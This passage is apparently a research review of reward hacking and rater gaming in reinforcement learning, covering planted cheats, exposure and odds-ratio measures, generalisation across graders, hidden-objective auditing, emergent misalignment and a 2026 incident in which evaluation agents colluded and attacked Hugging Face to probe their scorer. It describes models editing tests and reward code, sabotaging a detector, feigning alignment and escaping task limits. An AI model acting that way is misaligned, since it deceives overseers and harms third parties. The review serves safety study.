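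Robometer's developers had already warned about wrong-object failures. According to Luo and colleagues, the developers showed that RoboReward gives such attempts high scores and that training then reinforces the mistake. Robometer turned out to have the same weakness, but its high overall accuracy made the problem harder to see.

These robot experiments are weak evidence of how often people would make the same mistakes, because the judges were vision-language models and neither research team trained a policy on people's ratings of its attempts. A person would be unlikely to mistake the top drawer for the middle one. But an annotator who sees a short clip for a few seconds might well accept the near-red cube, whose colour is 90% of the way from blue to the target's red.

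## What decides whether a given weakness is exploited?

A flawed reward does not always lead to gaming, as Huang and colleagues' original maths judge and some of Luo and colleagues' robot runs showed. One reason is that training can only reward behaviour the policy produces.

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a measure that a developer can calculate before training:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

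The policy generated 256 answers at each training step, so multiplying the chance that an answer is a rewarded cheat by 256 gives the expected number of such cheats per step at the start of training.

### When the most accepted cheat comes second

In one of their experiments, a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) answered maths problems and another small model judged the answers. Beforehand, the researchers fine-tuned the answering model so that it occasionally wrote one of two worthless answers. One was a statement that an advanced algorithm had found the answer correct. The other was a statement that the answer was correct, with a promise of a proof from unnamed theorems.

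| | Algorithm claim | Promised proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| Expected rewards per step | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The promised proof was more likely to fool the judge, but the policy wrote the algorithm claim almost four times as often. The algorithm claim therefore earned more rewards at first, and its use rose sharply at step 60. In a repeat run, the algorithm claim rose at step 50, and the promised proof followed at step 70 and had replaced it by step 300.

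The replacement happens because an outcome becomes more common when its reward exceeds the average of its competitors. At the start, the judge accepted only about 21% of the policy's answers, so both cheats did much better than average. Once the algorithm claim made up most of the answers, the average approached 61%, and only answers the judge accepted more often than that could still become more common. The promised proof met that condition, so it could spread as long as the policy still wrote it. In the original run the policy had stopped writing it by then, so the algorithm claim stayed dominant. Exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first, but acceptance matters more afterwards.

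### Fourteen cheats and seven judges

The main experiment used 14 kinds of cheat, all worthless answers, including a lone brace, random characters and fake system messages. Lyu and colleagues planted all of them in the policy by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples. Each cheat made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a cheat that judges often accepted was common in some and rare in others. They measured how often each policy wrote each cheat and recorded the exposure scores before training began.

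They then ran 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a cheat as exploited if the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. In the 12 runs where this happened, the first cheat exploited had the highest exposure every time, the highest acceptance rate in 6 runs and the highest starting frequency in 2.

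In the 24 runs with the four main judges, acceptance alone ranked an exploited cheat above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure and 85% for frequency. Probing the judge therefore finds most of the dangerous cheats but often puts them in the wrong order. Frequency mattered less than acceptance partly because the largest dose was only about 13 times the smallest. In an ordinary policy, one cheat might be thousands of times more common than another, and frequency would then matter more.

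The judge xVerify accepted each cheat on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy gamed it. With two other judges, the researchers repeated a run while automatically rejecting the cheat that had spread first. A different cheat then spread, only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. The general-hazard view predicts this when a developer closes one loophole, although here the researchers had planted the alternatives themselves.

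### Why cheating pays more on hard questions

All 12 runs that led to exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation. The judges' acceptance rate for planted cheats can't explain this difference, because it was the same on both kinds of problem.

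One possible explanation is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the judge gives each a 1 if it accepts it and a 0 if not. If the judge accepts only one, the group's average is 0.125, and subtracting that average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted answer a value of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. A successful cheat therefore changes the policy much more when honest attempts at the same problem fail. In the actual runs, the difference averaged about 2.6 times.

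Whether a cheat spreads also depends on how often the judge accepts other answers. On the hard problems, the algorithm claim's 61% acceptance rate was far above the 21% average, so training favoured it. On easy problems, the judges accepted about 61–67% of all answers, so the same rate would have given the claim little or no advantage. This helps to explain why some cheats on easy problems did not spread even with an expected nine rewards per step. Adjusting exposure for the average acceptance rate raised its accuracy in ranking exploited cheats above unexploited ones from 97% to 99%.

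The mix of problems from two source collections also differed between the hard and easy sets, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment were an extreme version of the same problem, because the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

Models may also try to cheat more often when a task is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each with a hidden solution or a bug the model could exploit. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. Since the experiment involved no training, GRPO's group average cannot explain the increase. If models behave the same way during training, hard tasks raise both how often they cheat and the reward for cheating.

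### When nobody plants the cheat

Lyu and colleagues also trained three policies without planted cheats, using hard problems and the judge that was easiest to fool. None of them exploited the judge within 300 steps, whereas all three matching policies with planted cheats did. The original model had written one of the 14 cheats only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from cheating, compared with 1.9 at the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs.

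In the exploited runs, the time before a cheat took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Extending that trend to an exposure of 0.03 rewards per step gives a wait of about 11,000 steps. This estimate is very rough because it goes far beyond the data, but it shows that a 300-step run is too short to rule out later exploitation at that exposure.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about which available cheat a policy will exploit first, but weak evidence that ordinary training will discover one. It used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and detectors for 14 cheats that other researchers had already published.

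The failure to find exploitation may not generalise either. Another run without planted cheats used the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned. The policy wrote only five of the known cheats in 76,800 answers and did not exploit the judge. Huang and colleagues' own policy did game that judge, after about 450 rounds of training, so whether a given weakness does harm can depend on the setup.

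Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested more models on a task with an obvious loophole. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a test program checks the result. But the model can also edit the test program or change the target. This is reward hacking rather than gaming a rater, but the cheat is certain to earn a reward. Even so, six of eight ready-made models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and got better at the arithmetic instead.

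The team then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test program. About 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had used when it could not find an answer. After this fine-tuning, most of the models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%. Nobody had planted the cheats, so a policy could realistically pick one up this way before its main training.

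Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated, and the researchers could only suggest that its earlier training was different. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that making models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning was also harder than expected. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

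### Biases that take longer to find

In their runs with planted biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues kept the same policy model and changed the reward. They used a test environment called CHERRL, in which a second AI judge added half a point whenever an answer contained the chosen feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

The table shows when exploitation began, which the researchers date to the step where the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The odds ratios help explain the timing.

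| Rewarded feature | Instructions: first exploited | Instructions: odds ratio | Medicine: first exploited | Medicine: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Friendly closing phrases | Never | Not reported | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| A fixed three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 | Never | Not reported |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

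Stopping the runs at step 300 would have revealed only three of the six exploited biases. The policy that learned self-praise, one of the late biases, scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, the lowest of four policies. Two policies that had found other biases much earlier scored 43.2 and 44.4, and a policy trained without any planted bias scored 47.4.

The researchers call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its *discoverability*. They explain it by how often the feature appears in good answers compared with poor ones during the first 60 steps:

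odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in poor answers

Odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. If 10% of good answers and 18% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.22, and the ratio of good to poor is about 0.5. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Training for quality does not have this effect on a feature that appears mainly in poor answers.

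Within each set of tasks, biases with higher ratios were always exploited earlier. But each set had only three exploited biases, and the ratio doesn't account for how common the feature is. A phrase that appears in 1% of answers can have the same ratio as one that appears in 30%. The researchers suspect that the other two biases were not exploited because their features were rare, but this remains untested because they do not report how often those features appeared.

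*Exploitability* is how quickly the behaviour spreads after the policy finds it. The particular words spread from 20% to 60% of medical answers in 18 steps, while the three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked for each feature, the starting model produced the format correctly 66% of the time and the other features 95–100% of the time. The policy apparently had to learn to produce the format before it could exploit the bias. The format may also have conflicted with what users requested, which would have lowered the quality score.

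Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 had less effect than one might expect. It brought exploitation of the particular words forward from step 133 to step 70, but exploitation of the format only from step 316 to step 262, and the format then spread no faster. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, so a larger bonus does not change the policy proportionally more.

### Four conditions and the training recipe

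The two accounts cover different parts of the process. Lyu and colleagues measure how often a cheat appears once, before training, so exposure does not reflect whether a feature becomes more common as the policy improves. The odds ratio measures that change but not the starting frequency. In CHERRL, the second judge gives the same bonus whenever it detects the feature, so differences in acceptance probably explain little of the timing.

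Together they suggest that a policy tends to exploit a flaw when four conditions hold. First, the policy already produces the behaviour or can reach it through small rewarded changes, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Second, the judge accepts the behaviour more often than competing answers. Third, the task is hard enough that honest attempts often fail. Fourth, training lasts long enough for the rewards to add up. These conditions are not strict requirements. In CHERRL, for example, an answer could earn the bonus for self-praise on top of its score for quality, so a policy could gain from the bias even when it was already answering well.

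Training details also affect the outcome. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 runs in which small models learned to write programs. The models could cheat by writing their own tests or by fitting the visible examples, so this too was reward hacking without a human or AI judge. The researchers measured how long each policy took to reach the point where at least half of its answers were cheats. Policies that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer.

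Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate could greatly alter when cheating began. More answers per problem could lead to earlier cheating, presumably because the policy was more likely to sample a rare cheat. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier cheating than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few correct answers compete with the cheats. That suggestion fits the explanation based on GRPO's group average.

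A simulator built from ten runs of a smaller model predicted when cheating would typically begin in a larger one, with an average error of 11%. Four problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed cheating by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary ones. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, likewise argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as flawed rewards.

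These results are compatible with exposure, which ranks cheats within one run, where the training recipe is the same for all of them. But one finding shows that frequency must be measured carefully. When models could earn full reward by passing the visible examples, they fairly often wrote ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass, and much more rarely wrote the expected outputs into the program. Yet writing in the outputs eventually took over. A likely reason is that it works on almost any problem, whereas a particular faulty method may work on only one. This would also explain why a model that does not carry cheating from one problem to another is harder to corrupt.

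Exposure to a rare cheat is also hard to measure. A cheat that never appeared in the 4,000 answers Lyu and colleagues sampled from a policy could still receive up to 0.19 rewards per step. At that rate, their timing trend implies that it would take off after about 1,600 steps. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often rare exploits occur by giving the model the beginnings of reasoning that tends to lead to them, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Sampling also can't measure exposure to a cheat that nobody knows to look for.

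### Do more capable policies find more flaws?

Older experiments suggested that more capable agents are more likely to exploit flawed rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards and varied their capabilities, for example by changing model size or training length. More capable agents often earned a higher training reward but a lower true reward. Behaviour sometimes changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

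Recent evidence on model size from language models is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, models with three or four billion parameters cheated less than most of the larger ones after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions. But Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which at least 5% were cheats, and one of these models then cheated about 80% of the time. The 5% sets held only about 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so small models may need a higher proportion of cheats rather than a higher number. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, larger policies wrote better answers but exploited the weak judge about as much as the small one did.

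*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared how well coding agents did on tests they could see and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models passed most of the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the strongest models still had one. The benchmark tested finished models, however, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained them further on the visible tests.

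Greater capability could plausibly both promote and discourage gaming. A more capable policy can produce behaviour that a weaker one cannot, such as the three-part format that Qwen3-4B had difficulty with. It also solves more tasks honestly, which raises the average reward that a cheat has to beat. These extra honest successes might make gaming less likely on a fixed set of tasks, but developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which removes that protection. Separating the two effects would require comparing small and large policies on tasks they solve equally often, which none of these studies did.

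## Does a model that games one grader go on to game others?

The previous experiments mostly tested policies on the kinds of task they had trained on. A commercial model trains on many kinds of task with many graders, including automatic tests, human raters and AI raters. Learning to game one grader may or may not lead it to game others.

Gaming can carry over to other graders when the same trick works on several of them. For example, a policy that Liu and colleagues trained against a small judge also fooled GPT-4.1. This only requires the graders to share a weakness. A policy might instead learn a general habit, such as looking for whatever a grader fails to check, and then find new tricks for new graders. Worse, learning to cheat might make a model behave badly even where it has nothing to gain from a grader, for example by sabotaging a colleague's work. A trick that works on two graders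 does not show that the policy has learned a general habit, and a habit of gaming graders does not imply wider misconduct.

### From one loophole to the next

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* gave early evidence in 2024 that gaming a grader can become a general habit. The researchers wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer earned the reward, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of them. In one training set, the model earned a point for telling people what they already believed, even if they had missed an event that proved them wrong. In the other four sets, the bad answers were more serious, such as choosing an unethical action that would win someone's approval.

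After training, the model chose the bad answer 2.6 times as often as before on the datasets it had not trained on. The increase ranged from one percentage point on a task about hiding an incriminating email to 19 points on a task about choosing code. The model also reasoned more often about what its questioner believed and how its answer would score, which may explain why the behavior carried over. But these tasks listed the bad answer as an option, so the model did not have to find its own way to game the grader.

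Also in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of increasingly serious loopholes. The series began with flattering users about their politics and went on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The final task, which the model never trained on, let it edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%), while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The experiment showed that flattery could lead to tampering, but only rarely and after training designed to encourage it.

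In later experiments, cheating carried over more readily between coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on two standard coding benchmarks. On the puzzles, each model had settled on one trick. A seven-billion-parameter model almost always overwrote the test program, while a three-billion-parameter model always changed the target number.

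*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that a model that had learned to cheat on the same puzzles went on to write the expected answers into its solutions to LeetCode programming problems, although it had never seen that kind of cheating in training. A model trained on LeetCode problems instead cheated no more than the untrained model, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. However, the researchers had modified the new tasks to use a test program very similar to the one in the puzzles, so the model did not have to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of grader.

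In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of tasks, using many coding environments whose loopholes required different tricks. Both models then attempted more cheats in environments they had not trained in, and succeeded more often. In one of these environments, a model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. It also found a loophole the researchers had not expected, which was to do the long calculations before the timer started.

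The models gamed unfamiliar environments inconsistently, though, and often gave up after trying one exploit. In a maze task, they could have found and gamed the file that calculated the reward, but they rarely looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. They add that longer or more varied training might have produced such a drive.

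EleutherAI noticed that after fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were prompted to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when prompted.

### From automatic tests to raters

Most of these graders were automatic tests, so they provide limited evidence about human and AI raters. A policy can overwrite a test file but not a person's judgement, and a persuasive explanation won't make a failing program pass a test. The specific tricks therefore mostly don't transfer, but a more general tendency might, such as attending to how someone will score the work instead of whether it is good.

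The closest evidence comes from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). The researchers trained a policy called the Hacker on one kind of flawed reward at a time and measured its behaviour on the others. Training it to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Gaming can therefore transfer between tests and raters in both directions. But the Hacker was built to exploit flaws, and gaming might transfer less in a policy that also earns rewards for honest work.

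In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as a poem written to satisfy a scoring rule rather than to be good. The models then cheated on new tasks and, when they could choose their grader, tended to prefer a less knowledgeable one. That preference matters for human and AI raters, but a model that learned to cheat by imitating written examples may behave differently from one that discovered cheating through reward.

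A model can game several graders without having a general habit of gaming. If a developer's graders all have flaws, reinforcement learning could find a separate trick for each. Evidence for a general habit has to come from graders that the model was not trained against.

### A model taught what reward models like

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately created a model that games the reward models used in RLHF, to test whether auditors could discover the habit. They call this *reward-model sycophancy*, meaning that a model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users would not want it.

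The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to any recipe with chocolate in it and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They used language models to write fake news stories, research abstracts and company memos describing these biases, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and removed training examples where any of the other five could apply.

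After only reading about the biases, the model exploited them about as often as the original Claude did. After training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases, it exploited those much more, but it also exploited the five that training had never rewarded. The team then tested biases outside the original 52. They gave the model several news articles, one of which said that reward models favored code blocks, and asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a pointless code block.

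A policy that had only memorised 47 tricks would not do this, so the model had apparently learned to act on information about its grader. That habit could carry over from one rater to another, but the model needed information about the new grader's preferences. The experiment does not show that a model would discover an unknown rater's weakness by itself, or that ordinary training would produce the habit, since the researchers explained dozens of biases and then rewarded them.

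The team also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then asked four groups to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three groups had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth group could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Marks and colleagues warn that the audit may have been unrealistically easy for the three successful groups, because the training data contained documents that openly described the biases. A habit that developed naturally might come from many scattered examples that never mention a reward model.

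Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They trained directly on pairs of answers, one that exploited many biases and one that exploited few, instead of using reinforcement learning. This model also exploited the five held-out biases. When they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, its exploitation did not extend to those biases. This suggests that training on the contrast between high- and low-scoring answers generalizes better than imitating high-scoring answers alone, though it is a single comparison.

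The replication also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited different biases, such as adding film recommendations or needless decimal places. The same pattern appeared when the model read the documents about reward models. This is consistent with a shared habit behind the separate tricks, but the pattern also appeared with ordinary technical text.

Neither experiment measures how often ordinary models behave this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could. It uses invented documents to give a model contrasting beliefs about what graders want, then checks whether the model's behaviour follows them.

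### Does cheating lead to other misconduct?

Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of cheating, but some of the resulting behaviour was harmful. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the trained models could express a desire for dictatorship or try to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, all of Taylor's models became more likely to cheat on new tasks, but only some developed other misconduct.

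In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect after reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model how to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through made-up documents in its training data. They then trained it in coding environments where these cheats worked and which Anthropic had used to train its commercial models.

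Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread to other misconduct, as did more varied safety training. A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model before each task that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but other misconduct fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens those traits. When cheating is allowed,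 it no longer implies that the model is behaving badly.

### Attempts to reproduce the spread

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and coding environments are private. Three groups tried with open models and got different results.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread of misconduct and the remedy. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and described the cheats in the prompt. Misconduct on unrelated tests increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

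They then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it later learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its runs had average misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how cheating will spread to other behaviour.

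Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported weaker and less consistent effects in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models. In one test, a model working for a trading firm could benefit by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Two runs of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. The same runs scored no more than 10% on the three other tests that the researchers list separately, so their overall scores depended heavily on the trading-firm test. GPT-OSS 120b showed little extra misconduct when the prompt described the cheats, and never learned to cheat when only the documents described them.

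Inoculation prompting did not clearly help in these experiments. Average misconduct was highest with a prompt that asked the model to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a later discussion that the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. The prompt's wording may also matter. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that complicated bad habits needed very specific prompts, which a developer could write only after identifying the habit.

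Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating led to almost no other misconduct. Their two models cheated often but scored near zero on MacDiarmid's six misconduct tests, except for one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. When training kept rewarding cheating despite a prompt that condemned it in the strongest terms, the models stopped obeying the prompt but showed no other misconduct. In a comment on the post, another researcher mentioned several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way that had gone unpublished because they failed. Leaving out such results would make the published record look more alarming than it should.

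Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover the cheats, while the other studies described cheats to the models in prompts or documents. A description might lead a model to see many different tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. But bad behaviour also spread little in GPT-OSS 120b when Golechha's team described the cheats to it, so the choice of model may matter at least as much. The model can still be made to misbehave broadly, as Yudelson and Ivanov showed with both of their models by having them imitate bad examples.

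These results are only indirect evidence about the gaming of raters. If misconduct spreads because a model already associates cheating with bad character, it should spread more when the behaviour is more clearly cheating. Overwriting a test and inventing a quotation to win over a reader are both obviously dishonest. Writing longer answers because a judge overrates them is less obviously dishonest, so it might have little effect on behaviour other than length. None of these experiments tested that prediction on a policy that had learned to game human ratings.

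### Agents that look for the scorer

Besides writing misleading answers, software agents can open files, run programs and sometimes reach the system that grades them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Most of the work was reviewing contracts.

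In one loop, an AI judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tried to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the software could not read, so the software recorded a 3 every time. Because 3 happened to be close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the empty rubric.

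In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true pass rate was 68%. A third loop deleted correct rules from its instructions because a data-processing mistake had reversed some of the labels. The loops only selected among instructions and did not change any model's weights, so a system can exploit one faulty measure after another without having learned a habit of cheating. The report has a single author and test sets of only 9 to 100 cases, and most of the failures involved automatic measures rather than a judge's opinion.

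There is also evidence that commercial training makes models think more about their graders. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was scored or supervised, even in games and safety tests. Its researchers call this *metagaming*. A model can think about its grader without gaming it, and the researchers wrote that successful reward hacking remained very rare, in a passage quoted in the discussion of a critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*.

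A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer.

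Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to pass honestly because of mistakes in the test. From what they had read about the test, the agents also believed that an AI model would read the record of their work and reject solutions obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so much of their effort went into fooling a judge that did not exist. This resembles the auditing experiment, where the model acted on a news story about reward models, but nobody had set out to train these agents to behave this way.

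The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their reasoning about disguising their work concerned the automatic scorer and rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. But the investigators relied partly on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and they could not run their own tests on the main model.

The incident shows what already trained agents did when they faced an unfamiliar scorer during an evaluation. It does not show training rewarding an attack, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, but the investigators did not examine this either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking as a common problem in both training and evaluations, and persistence as a useful trait that can make misbehaviour worse.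 That is consistent with a habit learned from earlier graders, but establishing the cause would require a comparison with agents trained without exploitable rewards.

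## How should a training pipeline be overseen if its raters can be gamed?

Nearly every rater in these experiments, human or AI, made some mistake that a policy could exploit, so a developer who trains on ratings needs safeguards. The developer can test the rater before training, restrain the policy during training, or check the finished policy against evidence it never trained on. The developer can also try to improve the rater, usually with help from another model.

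### Before training: test the rater by type of mistake

An average accuracy figure can hide a rater's failure to catch an important type of mistake, as Robometer's did with the wrong drawer. An audit therefore needs to test the rater on each type of mistake separately.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated how different features of a conversation affected a reward model's score. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. The developers wanted to reward two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, while the other 17, such as eloquence, might affect the score by accident. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

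The team compared an open reward model before and after training on this dataset. Training raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and cut the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had therefore learned to favor harmless replies, as intended, but it still rewarded eloquence. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to contradict the human choice.

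In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model preferred the reply that people had rejected. In 8% of pairs, it had agreed with them before training but disagreed afterwards. Some of these disagreements may be due to annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. It would be worth having an expert review the disputed pairs, because the figures alone can't show who was wrong.

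An audit like this should use outputs from the policy that the developer is about to train, as exposure audits do, because those outputs show which mistakes the policy already makes. The audit is incomplete if the replies come from an old dataset. It also needs enough examples of each mistake. If a judge rejects all of 20 examples of one kind of bad output, its true acceptance rate for that kind of output could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it rejects all of 100 examples, the limit falls to 3%. A developer may have to write examples of rare failures by hand. The results also go out of date as training changes the policy's outputs.

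### During training: penalties, stopping and ensembles

A KL penalty relies on bad behaviour being further from the starting policy than good behaviour is. This is often true of bizarre tricks. If the starting policy uses a trick once in 10,000 outputs, using it every time requires a KL distance of at least 9.2. But Luo and colleagues' robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and raising that to 25% requires a distance of only about 0.04. A penalty strong enough to prevent such a small change would also prevent most learning.

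Early stopping works best if the policy improves first and games the rater later, but the robot's successes and wrong-drawer failures increased together. The developer also needs a measure other than the training reward to decide when to stop.

Another precaution is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and use the lowest of their scores or subtract points when they disagree. If one model scores a strange answer 8 and another scores it 3, the policy receives a reward of 3 under the lowest-score method. An ensemble works when its models make different mistakes.

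Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a test that shows what an ensemble of reward models can catch. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust.

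The divergence shows that the policy had begun to exploit quirks of one reward model, and an ensemble of the two would have rewarded this less. However, the same pool of crowdworkers had supplied both halves of the ratings. If those workers overrated confident answers, both reward models would learn to do the same, and their scores would rise together. An ensemble protects against that kind of mistake only if its members are trained on ratings from people with different weaknesses or different evidence.

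### During training: fresh ratings

Bai and colleagues also collected new ratings as the policy changed. Roughly once a week, they gave crowdworkers the latest models to talk to, then retrained the reward model and the policy on the new comparisons. The early data contained few excellent replies, so the first reward models had little training in telling a good reply from a better one. The weekly updates supplied more of those replies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. The team repeated the comparison with the amount of data held fixed, to check that the benefit did not come merely from more data.

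Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that has drifted away from its raters, as with the endless Pong rallies, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. More ratings from Wen and colleagues' hurried readers would probably have taught the reward model to score invented statistics even higher. It was also crowdworkers who judged the updated models to be better, so the improvement does not rule out mistakes that they all shared.

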